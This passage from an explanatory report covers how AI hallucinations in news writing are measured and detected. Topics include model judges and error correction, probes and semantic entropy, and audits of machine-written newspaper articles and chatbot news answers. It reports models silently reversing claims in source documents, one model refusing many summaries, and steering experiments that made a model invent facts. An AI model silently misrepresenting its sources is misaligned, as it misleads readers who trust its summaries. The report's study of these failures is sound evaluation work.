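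Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this formula are still too narrow when a test has few clusters. The best remedy is to collect more articles. For the same number of checks, testing six names in each of 100 articles is at least as informative as testing 12 in each of 50, and usually more so.

An evaluator testing two models against each other should have both write about the same events and compare the results event by event. Some events are hard for every model, and this method keeps variation in difficulty from obscuring the difference between the models.

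### Human annotators

People disagree about whether a source supports a claim, and a test should measure how much. The usual method is to have two people label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The share on which they agree can be misleading, though, because two people who both mark nearly everything as supported will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

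κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of claims and each marks 90% of them as supported. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is mediocre, since a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Min and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.93 for InstructGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI if both annotators used each label about as often as it occurs in the full results. The gap is wider in kappa because most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, so more of the agreement could have been due to chance.

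Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote an article or see a program's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products, acknowledges that its labelling form showed annotators a model judge's verdict, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. The people who checked GPT-4's labels for Liang and colleagues faced the same risk.

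### Model judges

Human checking is too expensive for large tests. Min and colleagues later scored 6,500 biographies using a model judge, a language model that grades whether a source supports each claim. They estimated that having people do it would have cost $26,000.

A model used as a judge needs access to the source text. When ChatGPT graded its own biographies from memory, it rated 90% of the claims as supported, although people had found support for only 58%. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65%. Most of its remaining errors were still unsupported claims that it accepted, which overstated the tested model's accuracy.

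Judges can be less accurate in languages other than English. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, tested MiniCheck-7B, a judge trained only on English, on answers that models had written from encyclopedia articles. It scored 79% in English and 66% in French, where guessing would score 50%. A much larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 80% in English and 76% in French.

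A judge might also favour text by models from the same company. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested this and found practically no difference between the judge's errors on items from its own vendor's model and its errors on the rest. The judge only matched titles against a catalogue, without being shown which model had produced them, so the result might differ for news claims.

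### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct for it. Let sensitivity be the share of truly unsupported entities that the judge flags, and specificity the share of supported entities that it correctly passes. The judge's flags then come from two groups, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

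Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92% grades the 600 entities from the 50 articles and flags 83 of them, or 13.8%. The corrected rate is (0.138 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.72, or about 8%, which matches the human count. More than half of the flags were false alarms, the same base-rate problem that detectors have.

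Uncorrected rates also understate differences between models. With this judge, a model that invents 2% of its entities would have a measured rate of 9.4%, and one that invents 10% would have a measured rate of 15.2%. The second model invents entities five times as often, but its measured rate would be only about 60% higher.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need a calibration sample labelled by both people and the judge. Small errors in these estimates can change the corrected rate a lot. If the judge's specificity were 88% instead of 92%, the corrected rate in the example would drop from 8% to under 3%. At 86%, it would be negative, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labels.

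*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample. If the sample in the example had 200 supported and 50 unsupported entities, a simple version of the formula would give an interval of about 2% to 14% around the corrected 8%, even before allowing for errors that cluster within articles. Most of that width comes from the specificity estimate, so when errors are rare, it makes sense to spend most of the labelling budget on supported entities.

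The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models answering biology questions. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how good a judge is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. In such a case, correcting both models with one set of error rates can make the worse model look better, with an interval that excludes the true value. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore have people label a sample from each. If the denominator is close to zero for either model, no formula can make the comparison reliable, and the evaluator needs a better judge or more human checking.

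### Sources that the model disagrees with

Most source-grounded tests use ordinary, accurate documents. In October 2026, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, showed that such tests can miss an important kind of error. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair were the same except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They then asked models to summarise each document and measured

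faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of conflicting documents

with both terms as percentages. All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 67% of the conflicting documents faithfully. Within model families, larger versions tended to have larger gaps.

In the most dangerous failure, which the researchers call silent inversion, the summary reports the opposite of the source without telling the reader. On documents about health, science and social groups, one version of the open model Tulu 3 did this 47% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it 1% of the time but refused to write a summary in 47% of cases. A refusal is far less harmful because the user can see it, so a single unfaithfulness rate that counts both hides a large difference between the models.

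The researchers also count hedging as a failure, for example changing "confirmed" to "claims", although a careful news reporter would sometimes do the same. Hedging was the main failure when they gave models 328 real social media posts containing false health information. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but silent inversion almost disappeared. The figures for the artificial reports may therefore overstate how often models would reverse claims in the kind of material a newsroom handles.

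Even so, reporters regularly have to report false claims. If a politician says that a vaccine causes infertility, an accurate article has to report that statement and can then explain that it is wrong. A model that reverses the claim without saying so misrepresents the speaker. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to extract each document's conclusion almost word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap grew to 45 points, which is worrying for anyone who uses a model to pull quotations from speeches.

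A test that has a model write news from source documents should include some documents with false or offensive claims, ideally each paired with a copy that is identical except that the claims are accurate. Checkers have to compare the article with the document, not with what they know to be true, or they will reward the model for changing what the source says. They should also record separately whether the model refused, corrected a claim openly or changed it silently.

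Newsrooms can't rely on instructions to prevent the problem. When the researchers told 15 models to report the source faithfully, most improved, but five did worse. Without that instruction, one of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often summarised a false claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers because it forbade adding any opinion or knowledge.

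## Flagging invented names from the model's own uncertainty

An invented-entity rate measures how often a model makes up names, but it doesn't identify which names in a new article are made up, and checking every name against outside records takes time. Some researchers therefore look for signs of doubtful names in the model's own computations. If those computations differ when the model writes a name it has learned nothing about, a program could flag the name before anyone reads the article.

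### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found good evidence of such a difference. They asked two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

The researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word. Some patterns appeared almost only with known names, and others almost only with unknown ones. For example, a known-name pattern appeared for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-name pattern appeared for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

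The researchers also altered the patterns and found that they help determine whether the model answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" pattern, it made up details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it declined to discuss without the change. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

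### Scores from word probabilities

The simplest score for a name is the average negative log-likelihood of its words, which is high when the words are improbable. For a two-word name, it is −[log P(first word) + log P(second word)] / 2. Some detectors calculate the same average for a whole article, but without the minus sign. Some researchers score a name by its highest-scoring word instead of the average. A related measure, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

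Suppose a model reads a local news article without seeing the reporter's notes, and a program flags every name that scores above 3. The bus driver, the fire chief and the probabilities below are made up for this example.

| Name in the article | First word | Second word | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel, former German chancellor | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.26 | Passes correctly |
| Marcus Pellwick, a fire chief who doesn't exist | 0.05 | 0.004 | 4.26 | Correct flag |
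| Dawn Hessle, a genuine bus driver | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5.41 | False alarm |

Changing the threshold doesn't help. With a threshold of 5, the program would pass the invented fire chief and still flag the bus driver. Her name is improbable because hundreds of other names would fit the sentence equally well, and that is true of almost any private person in the news. If the model had the reporter's notes, it would probably give her name a much higher probability, since it could copy the name from them.

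An invented name can also score very low. In Brzozowski and Chung's test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. A name with that probability scores 0.20, which is lower than Merkel's score in the example.

### HalluEntity

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five uncertainty scores on their HalluEntity dataset, which contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 annotated "entities". The labels come from the human checks in the FActScore data. If a biography gave the right date of birth but the wrong town, the date counted as correct and the town as hallucinated. GPT-4o did most of the labelling from two worked examples, and the researchers checked and corrected it.

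The researchers use "entity" very broadly, to include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even single words such as "is". About 15% of the entities were hallucinated.

They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last two columns of the table use the threshold that gave each method its best F1.

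| Score | How it works | AUROC | Share of flags that are correct | Share of hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | Uses the probability of each word | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| **Entropy** | Measures the spread over possible next words | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| **CCP** | Compares alternative words that keep the meaning with those that contradict it | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| **SAR** | Gives more weight to words whose removal changes the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
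| **Focus** | Scores only keywords, adjusts for rare words and carries doubt forward from earlier words | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

CCP caught every hallucination, but only because it flagged everything. Focus did best, but more than three in five of its flags were wrong. Its AUROC may also overstate its performance, because Focus automatically gives a score of zero to words such as "is" and "to", which are nearly always labelled correct. It produced many false alarms on actual names, including the film title *A Bronx Tale* and the word "American", both of which were accurate.

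These errors have the same cause as the false alarm about the bus driver. A biography of an actor could mention any of 20 films next, so each title has a low probability even if the actor appeared in all of them. The score mixes uncertainty about which fact to mention with uncertainty about whether the fact is true. SAR has a different problem with names. It tends to miss hallucinated ones because it gives little weight to words whose removal barely changes its measure of the sentence's meaning, such as "Santa" in "Santa Cruz".

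Hallucinated words were also more common late in a sentence, making up 36% of the last six words but only 9% of the first six. But models generally find later words easier to predict, so a detector based on probability alone is most likely to flag early words, where errors are rarest. Focus partly corrects this by adding the uncertainty of earlier words to later ones, but it also produces more false alarms late in the sentence.

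The researchers had 17 open models read ChatGPT's biographies and used those models' probabilities instead of ChatGPT's own, so the results may understate what a model's own probabilities would reveal. The choice of model made little difference, and larger models were seldom much better. All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, where F1 was only about 0.2. That is discouraging for news tools, whose makers presumably aim for articles with few errors.

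A method that extracts facts from the text and looks for evidence to verify them does only somewhat better than Focus on this collection. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for such a method. Its advantage is larger on AUPRC (0.55 compared with 0.40 for Focus), which puts more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, though the scoring may not be exactly the same in the two papers.

### Semantic entropy

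Semantic entropy tries to measure doubt about the fact alone. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The entropy of the groups is then

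semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's word probabilities aren't available, p(c) can simply be the share of answers in the group, which worked about as well in their tests.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who runs the fire service in the nonexistent town of Eddermouth. It gives one name four times, another three times, a third twice and a fourth once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.85 bits. If all ten answers had named the same person, the entropy would be zero, however differently the model phrased them.

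Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic questions. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. It sometimes raised false alarms because of how it grouped the answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated these as different answers.

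Articles are harder to check than answers to single questions because a model may mention different facts each time it writes a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes several extra requests per claim.

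### Probes that score each word

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes.

To get training examples, the researchers had models write long answers full of specific details, on subjects including science, court cases and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and other details, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person could be counted as invented.

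The labels matched a person's judgement on 84% of 50 sampled items. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details it checked in the unaltered text.

For each word, the simplest probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

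Here h is the list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes the total into that range. The calculation adds almost nothing to the computing needed to write the text. A name's score is the highest score of any word or word piece in it, because often only one piece is wrong, such as the last two digits of a year. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, known as LoRA adapters.

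The table gives the AUROC of each method on text by Llama 3.3 70B. The probes' training data included trivia and long factual answers, some of them on medical topics, but did not include the collections used for the medical and maths rows.

| Kind of text | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long factual answers** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
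| **Medical answers** | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| **Trivia answers** | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| **Maths solutions** | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison may be a little unfair to semantic entropy on long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each name and had the model continue it ten times, rather than writing a question for each claim. A model could therefore produce several different but true continuations and appear uncertain. Even so, the probes' lead is large, and it held on the medical collection, which wasn't used to train them.

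Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on trivia compared with probes trained on trivia itself. The loss was about 0.10 when probes trained on trivia were tested on long answers. A developer who wants to check articles therefore can't rely on trivia questions for training.

The best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated details in long factual answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. If it did equally well on the earlier example of 50 articles, where 48 of 600 names had no support, it would flag about 35 of those 48 and about 55 of the other 552. Most of its flags would be wrong, but an editor could find nearly three-quarters of the unsupported names by looking up those 90 instead of all 600.

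Using the probe to stop the model automatically is less attractive, because on SimpleQA's short factual questions it prevented more than half of the correct answers along with most of the errors. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B would get about 212 of every 1,000 questions right and 549 wrong. When the researchers stopped the model whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, it got about 96 right and 95 wrong.

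LoRA adapters can also make the model's writing worse. Without safeguards, a smaller Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. Penalizing changes to the model's output during training prevented this drop with almost no loss in detection.

### Confident errors

All of these methods work best when the model's uncertainty shows. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that one Llama model gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten for about 12% of its hallucinations. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases. Training the model to vary its wording raised AUROC on the same question set from 0.71 to as much as 0.76.

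A model can even make a confident error about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had repeatedly answered correctly and added a short introduction before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The models then got some of the answers wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors counted as highly certain. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%. Simhi and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to be more certain of their errors than versions without that training.

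In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied errors that persist however a question is phrased. They call these "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that change from one attempt to the next. When two small models were allowed to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all errors. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the persistent errors that remained, but results varied widely between detectors. The detectors that read internal activations did best, which is another reason to prefer probes to word probabilities.

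### News tools and finished articles

These methods are mainly useful to the maker of a news-writing tool, who can read the model's activations as it writes. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise considers internal monitoring better suited to in-house teams than to outside checkers. An editor with a finished article usually doesn't know which model wrote it or what the prompt was. Semantic entropy can work without the model's internal numbers, but it still requires querying the same model.

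One partial workaround is to run a probe on text that a different model has already written. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. An editor with technical help could therefore run a suspect article through an open model with a probe attached. But the probes did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because a small model stores fewer obscure facts, so its probe may flag true details as invented. Articles by the latest commercial models would probably be even harder to check.

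Asking a chatbot to find its own errors is a poor substitute for measuring its uncertainty. When researchers asked two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68.

News also contains many real names that are new to the model. Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 titles of songs released after their models' training data ended, and the "unknown" patterns responded more often to these than to familiar names. The name of a newly elected councillor would probably have the same effect. If a tool writes from supplied documents, it makes more sense to check whether a name came from them. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how strongly the documents influence each word, including indirectly through earlier words. This improved detection on two test collections, but a name copied from a false document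 would still pass.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where a name begins and ends and another to detect whether it is hallucinated. But the main tests of word probabilities, semantic entropy and probes used biographies, quiz questions and long factual answers, and no test published in 2026 appears to be devoted to news articles or quotations.

Good results on names may not carry over to quotations. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are less suited to detecting false links between real things, and attributing a made-up remark to a real mayor is this kind of error. If a news tool has the transcript, it can search for the mayor's exact words, which takes less computation than any of these methods and doesn't depend on how certain the model was.

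## What audits of published news and AI news answers have found

Tests on biographies and quiz questions only indirectly indicate how many false claims reach people who follow the news. Several groups have examined news directly, some by checking published articles and others by asking chatbots about current events and marking the answers.

In January 2023, after outsiders pointed out mistakes, editors at the technology site CNET reviewed all 77 of its published stories written with an AI tool and corrected 41. Some of the corrections were minor. This early audit covered one site and one tool that is now obsolete, so it can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

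### Machine-written articles in American newspapers

Russell and colleagues ran a far larger audit in 2025. They started with 6,175 web addresses of American newspapers and kept the 1,528 that worked and had an active RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. Roughly twice a week between June 15 and September 15, a program downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed, for a total of 186,507. The sample leaves out print-only newspapers and most sites without a feed, and consists mainly of local and regional papers.

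The detector Pangram labelled 90.85% of the articles human-written, 5.24% AI-generated and about 4% mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others machine-written. In total, it flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated, and this share varied widely between groups.

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| **Newspapers with a print circulation under 100,000** | 9.3% |
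| **Newspapers with a print circulation over 100,000** | 1.7% |
| **In English** | 8.0% |
| **In other languages, mostly Spanish** | 31.0% |
| **From Maryland, the highest state** | 16.5% |
| **From New Hampshire, the lowest state** | 2.9% |

The circulation figures could mislead readers about small newspapers, because a minority of them use AI heavily and raise the average, while many others use little or none. When the researchers calculated a share for each paper, the smaller ones averaged 8.5% and the larger ones 5.0%, but the medians were 2.9% and 1.8%.

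The rate of AI use also varied by owner. Pangram flagged more than 15% of the articles from the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% of those from Hearst. AI use was highest in weather reports, high in science, technology and health, and lower in reports on war, crime and religion. Advance Publications, another large owner, had a rate of 81% for weather and discloses that it uses AI for these reports. Writing weather reports from official data is among the safer uses of a language model, because the facts come from a table and the text follows a template.

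A detector that made more mistakes on some topics than others could produce a similar pattern. Russell and colleagues tested for this with opinion articles from 2022, when few people could have used a chatbot, and found no significant difference between topics. But Pangram flagged only 5 of those 4,344 articles, too few to reveal a moderate bias. A comparison with a second detector, GPTZero, is more informative. It agreed with Pangram on about 98% of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 78% of 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written. Since both detectors rarely flag human writing, most of the articles they disagreed on were probably machine-written ones that GPTZero missed.

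The researchers also analysed 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 4.6% of these newspapers' opinion articles and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged opinion articles were by guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists, and almost none were by regular columnists. Nearly nine in ten were labelled mixed, which could mean anything from a paragraph polished with AI to a largely machine-written argument.

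To see when reporters started using AI, the researchers collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles they wrote before ChatGPT, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. The researchers chose reporters with at least three flagged articles, so these percentages don't describe reporters in general. But since Pangram flagged so few of their early articles, it is unlikely that it mistakes their natural style for a machine's.

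None of the ten told readers about using AI, and disclosure was rare elsewhere. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in 7. They also checked the newspapers' websites and found that twelve newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two prohibited it, and the other 186 had no public policy. The paper reports that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure counts every newspaper without a policy allowing it. It doesn't show that they all knowingly concealed AI use, because some editors may not have known that a contributor used a chatbot.

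Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes an EU transparency rule that has applied since August 2, 2026 to AI-generated text published to inform the public. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. Most newspapers could claim this exemption for their articles, so European readers may not see many more AI labels.

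### The hand check of 200 articles

Russell and colleagues then manually checked the accuracy of 100 articles labelled as AI-written and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the others. In an article that a person actually wrote, a "hallucinated" claim is an ordinary factual error.

One AI-labelled article, in The Advocate-Messenger, celebrated the newspaper's history and said that it still came out in print five days a week, when it comes out twice a week. An article in the Santa Fe Reporter gave a government programme's expiry year as 2030 instead of 2027. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting don't appear in the transcript, although many resemble things that people said there.

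In a fourth, less clear example, the Los Angeles Sentinel printed a sentence saying that "52 percent of adult women" in the country are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The real figure is 19%. The sentence begins with "We know", so it may be a quoted remark, in which case the speaker rather than the reporter may have made the mistake.

Each group had only 100 articles, so the percentages are rough. The 95% Wilson interval is about 32% to 51% for the AI-labelled articles and about 2% to 11% for the human-labelled ones. These ranges are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's statement that AI-labelled articles are 8.2 times more likely to contain a hallucination is much less certain, since a ratio of 4 or 15 would also fit the data.

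Besides chance, how the articles were chosen and checked could have affected the result. The paper doesn't say who checked the articles, how the 200 were chosen, or whether the checkers knew which label each article had. A checker who knows that a detector has labelled an article AI-generated may well look harder for mistakes in it. The paper also doesn't say how the checkers treated claims they could neither confirm nor refute, which are common in local news. It reports how often two people agreed about each article's topic, but gives no such figure for hallucinations.

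Two of the paper's authors founded Pangram, which benefits if its labels seem to predict errors. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the check without showing the checkers the labels. The conflict doesn't justify dismissing the result, since most of the authors work at universities and the examples come with sources that anyone can look up.

Even a blind check wouldn't show that AI caused all the extra errors. Pangram flagged more articles at certain small newspapers, which may also have fewer editors. An overworked reporter who uses a chatbot might have made more mistakes than average without it. Comparing AI-labelled and human-labelled articles from the same newspaper and on the same topic would largely settle this.

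### Most of the errors carry the human label

Suppose that the hand check gives the right rates for the whole audit. Out of every 10,000 articles, the errors would fall like this:

| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with an error | Articles with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated** | 524 | 41% | 215 |
| **Human-written** | 9,085 | 5% | 454 |

About two-thirds of the articles with errors in these two groups (454 of 669) carry the human label. Human-labelled articles are much more accurate, but there are 17 times as many of them. This share depends heavily on the 5% error rate, which is based on five articles. The share would be about 48% if the true rate were at the bottom of its interval, and about 83% if it were at the top. The calculation leaves out the roughly 400 mixed articles because the hand check didn't include any.

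An editor who deleted every AI-labelled article would therefore remove 215 articles with errors and 309 in which a checker would find none, and would leave 454 faulty articles online. The label is more useful for deciding which articles to check first. Someone who checked 500 articles would find errors in about 205 if they picked AI-labelled ones, and in about 25 if they picked human-labelled ones.

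### Quotations that look machine-written

Russell and colleagues also ran quotations through Pangram separately, using only those of about 50 words or more because the detector is unreliable on short passages. Among 30,462 articles with such quotations, Pangram classed at least one quotation as machine-written in 23.9% of the AI-labelled articles and 3.4% of the human-labelled ones.

These quotations aren't necessarily fabricated. Much of what newspapers quote comes by email from press offices, whose staff can draft statements with a chatbot. For example, the Calexico Chronicle ran an article about a grant for planting trees at schools, which Pangram labelled human-written. The researchers think a quotation in it about "healthier, more sustainable learning environments" was machine-written before it reached the reporter. If an official approved those words and sent them out, they are that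 official's statement, and the newspaper quoted it accurately.

Most of the 1,376 articles that contained a machine-like quotation were labelled human, and only 403 were labelled AI. The other 973 may well include many honest reports that reproduce a machine-written press release.

Quotations that look human-written are not necessarily authentic, either. Russell and colleagues found such quotations in 76.1% of the flagged articles and took this as a sign that many of these articles rely on authentic material. But a detector can only estimate who wrote the words. If a chatbot changes "this year" to "next year" in a mayor's real statement, the quotation will still look human, and so will one that a reporter invents without AI. Verifying the quotations would require comparing them with the press releases and recordings.

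### Chatbots with a file of documents

Published articles are the combined work of a model, a reporter and perhaps an editor. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested the tools alone, on a task an investigative reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions about the documents. The broadest question was about the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest was about the arguments in one court case, with testimony and page numbers required.

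The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, which gave 15 responses each from Gemini and NotebookLM. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses. One researcher then read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked every statement that the documents didn't support.

| Tool | Responses | With a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
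| **ChatGPT (GPT-5)** | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| **NotebookLM** | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40% either way. The counts in the table follow the paper's description of its method and fit the rest of the results better. They imply 36 hallucinations in total, so the five that the researcher rated "alarming" make up 14%, as the paper reports.

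Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because it finds relevant passages and cites them. That may be right, but 15 responses are very few. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM and about 20% to 64% for Gemini. The researchers describe their findings as directional.

The tools added confident interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as the claim that an article was written for a general audience. They also presented opinions as facts. For example, a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, became a statement that TikTok was dangerous. Most of the errors didn't involve invented names or wrong numbers.

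Checking names and figures won't catch this second kind of error. Suppose a document reads *Mayor Ilse Corrant told the council that the bus company wastes public money*, and a chatbot summarises it as *The bus company wastes public money*. Every word in the summary comes from the document, but a newspaper that printed it would be making the accusation itself and might have to defend it in court. A reporter therefore has to check who made the claim in each sentence of a summary.

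The paper's conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is slightly too strong, because several of the hallucinations it counted contained fabricated quotations. In another response, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. An invented quotation can harm a newspaper more than several unsupported remarks about a document's intended audience, but reporters still need to check for both.

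### News questions put to AI assistants

Most people who get news from a chatbot ask a question without uploading documents, so the answer depends on the chatbot's training data or search results. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested such answers in 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

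The broadcasters asked the assistants common questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. According to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), the journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

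The audit found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with 31% of answers giving missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated details, affected 20%. One answer to Deutsche Welle's own questions named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%, so the overall rate of 45% doesn't describe any of the four well.

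The EBU's announcement of the results doesn't include a separate rate for altered quotations, and the 20% figure for accuracy can't be used to estimate how many quotations in the answers were wrong. The EBU's toolkit for improving such answers, published alongside the study, treats fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations as separate errors, which makes sense because they need different corrections.

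The broadcasters have a stake in the subject, since assistants use their reporting to answer questions and the broadcasters are campaigning for regulators to act. Hiding the assistant's name kept the journalists from favouring particular companies, but they still knew that a machine had written every answer. The study would have been stronger if the journalists had also marked some answers by human reporters without knowing it. The published results don't show how often a strict marker would find a significant issue in the broadcasters' own short news items.

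### Finding the article behind an excerpt

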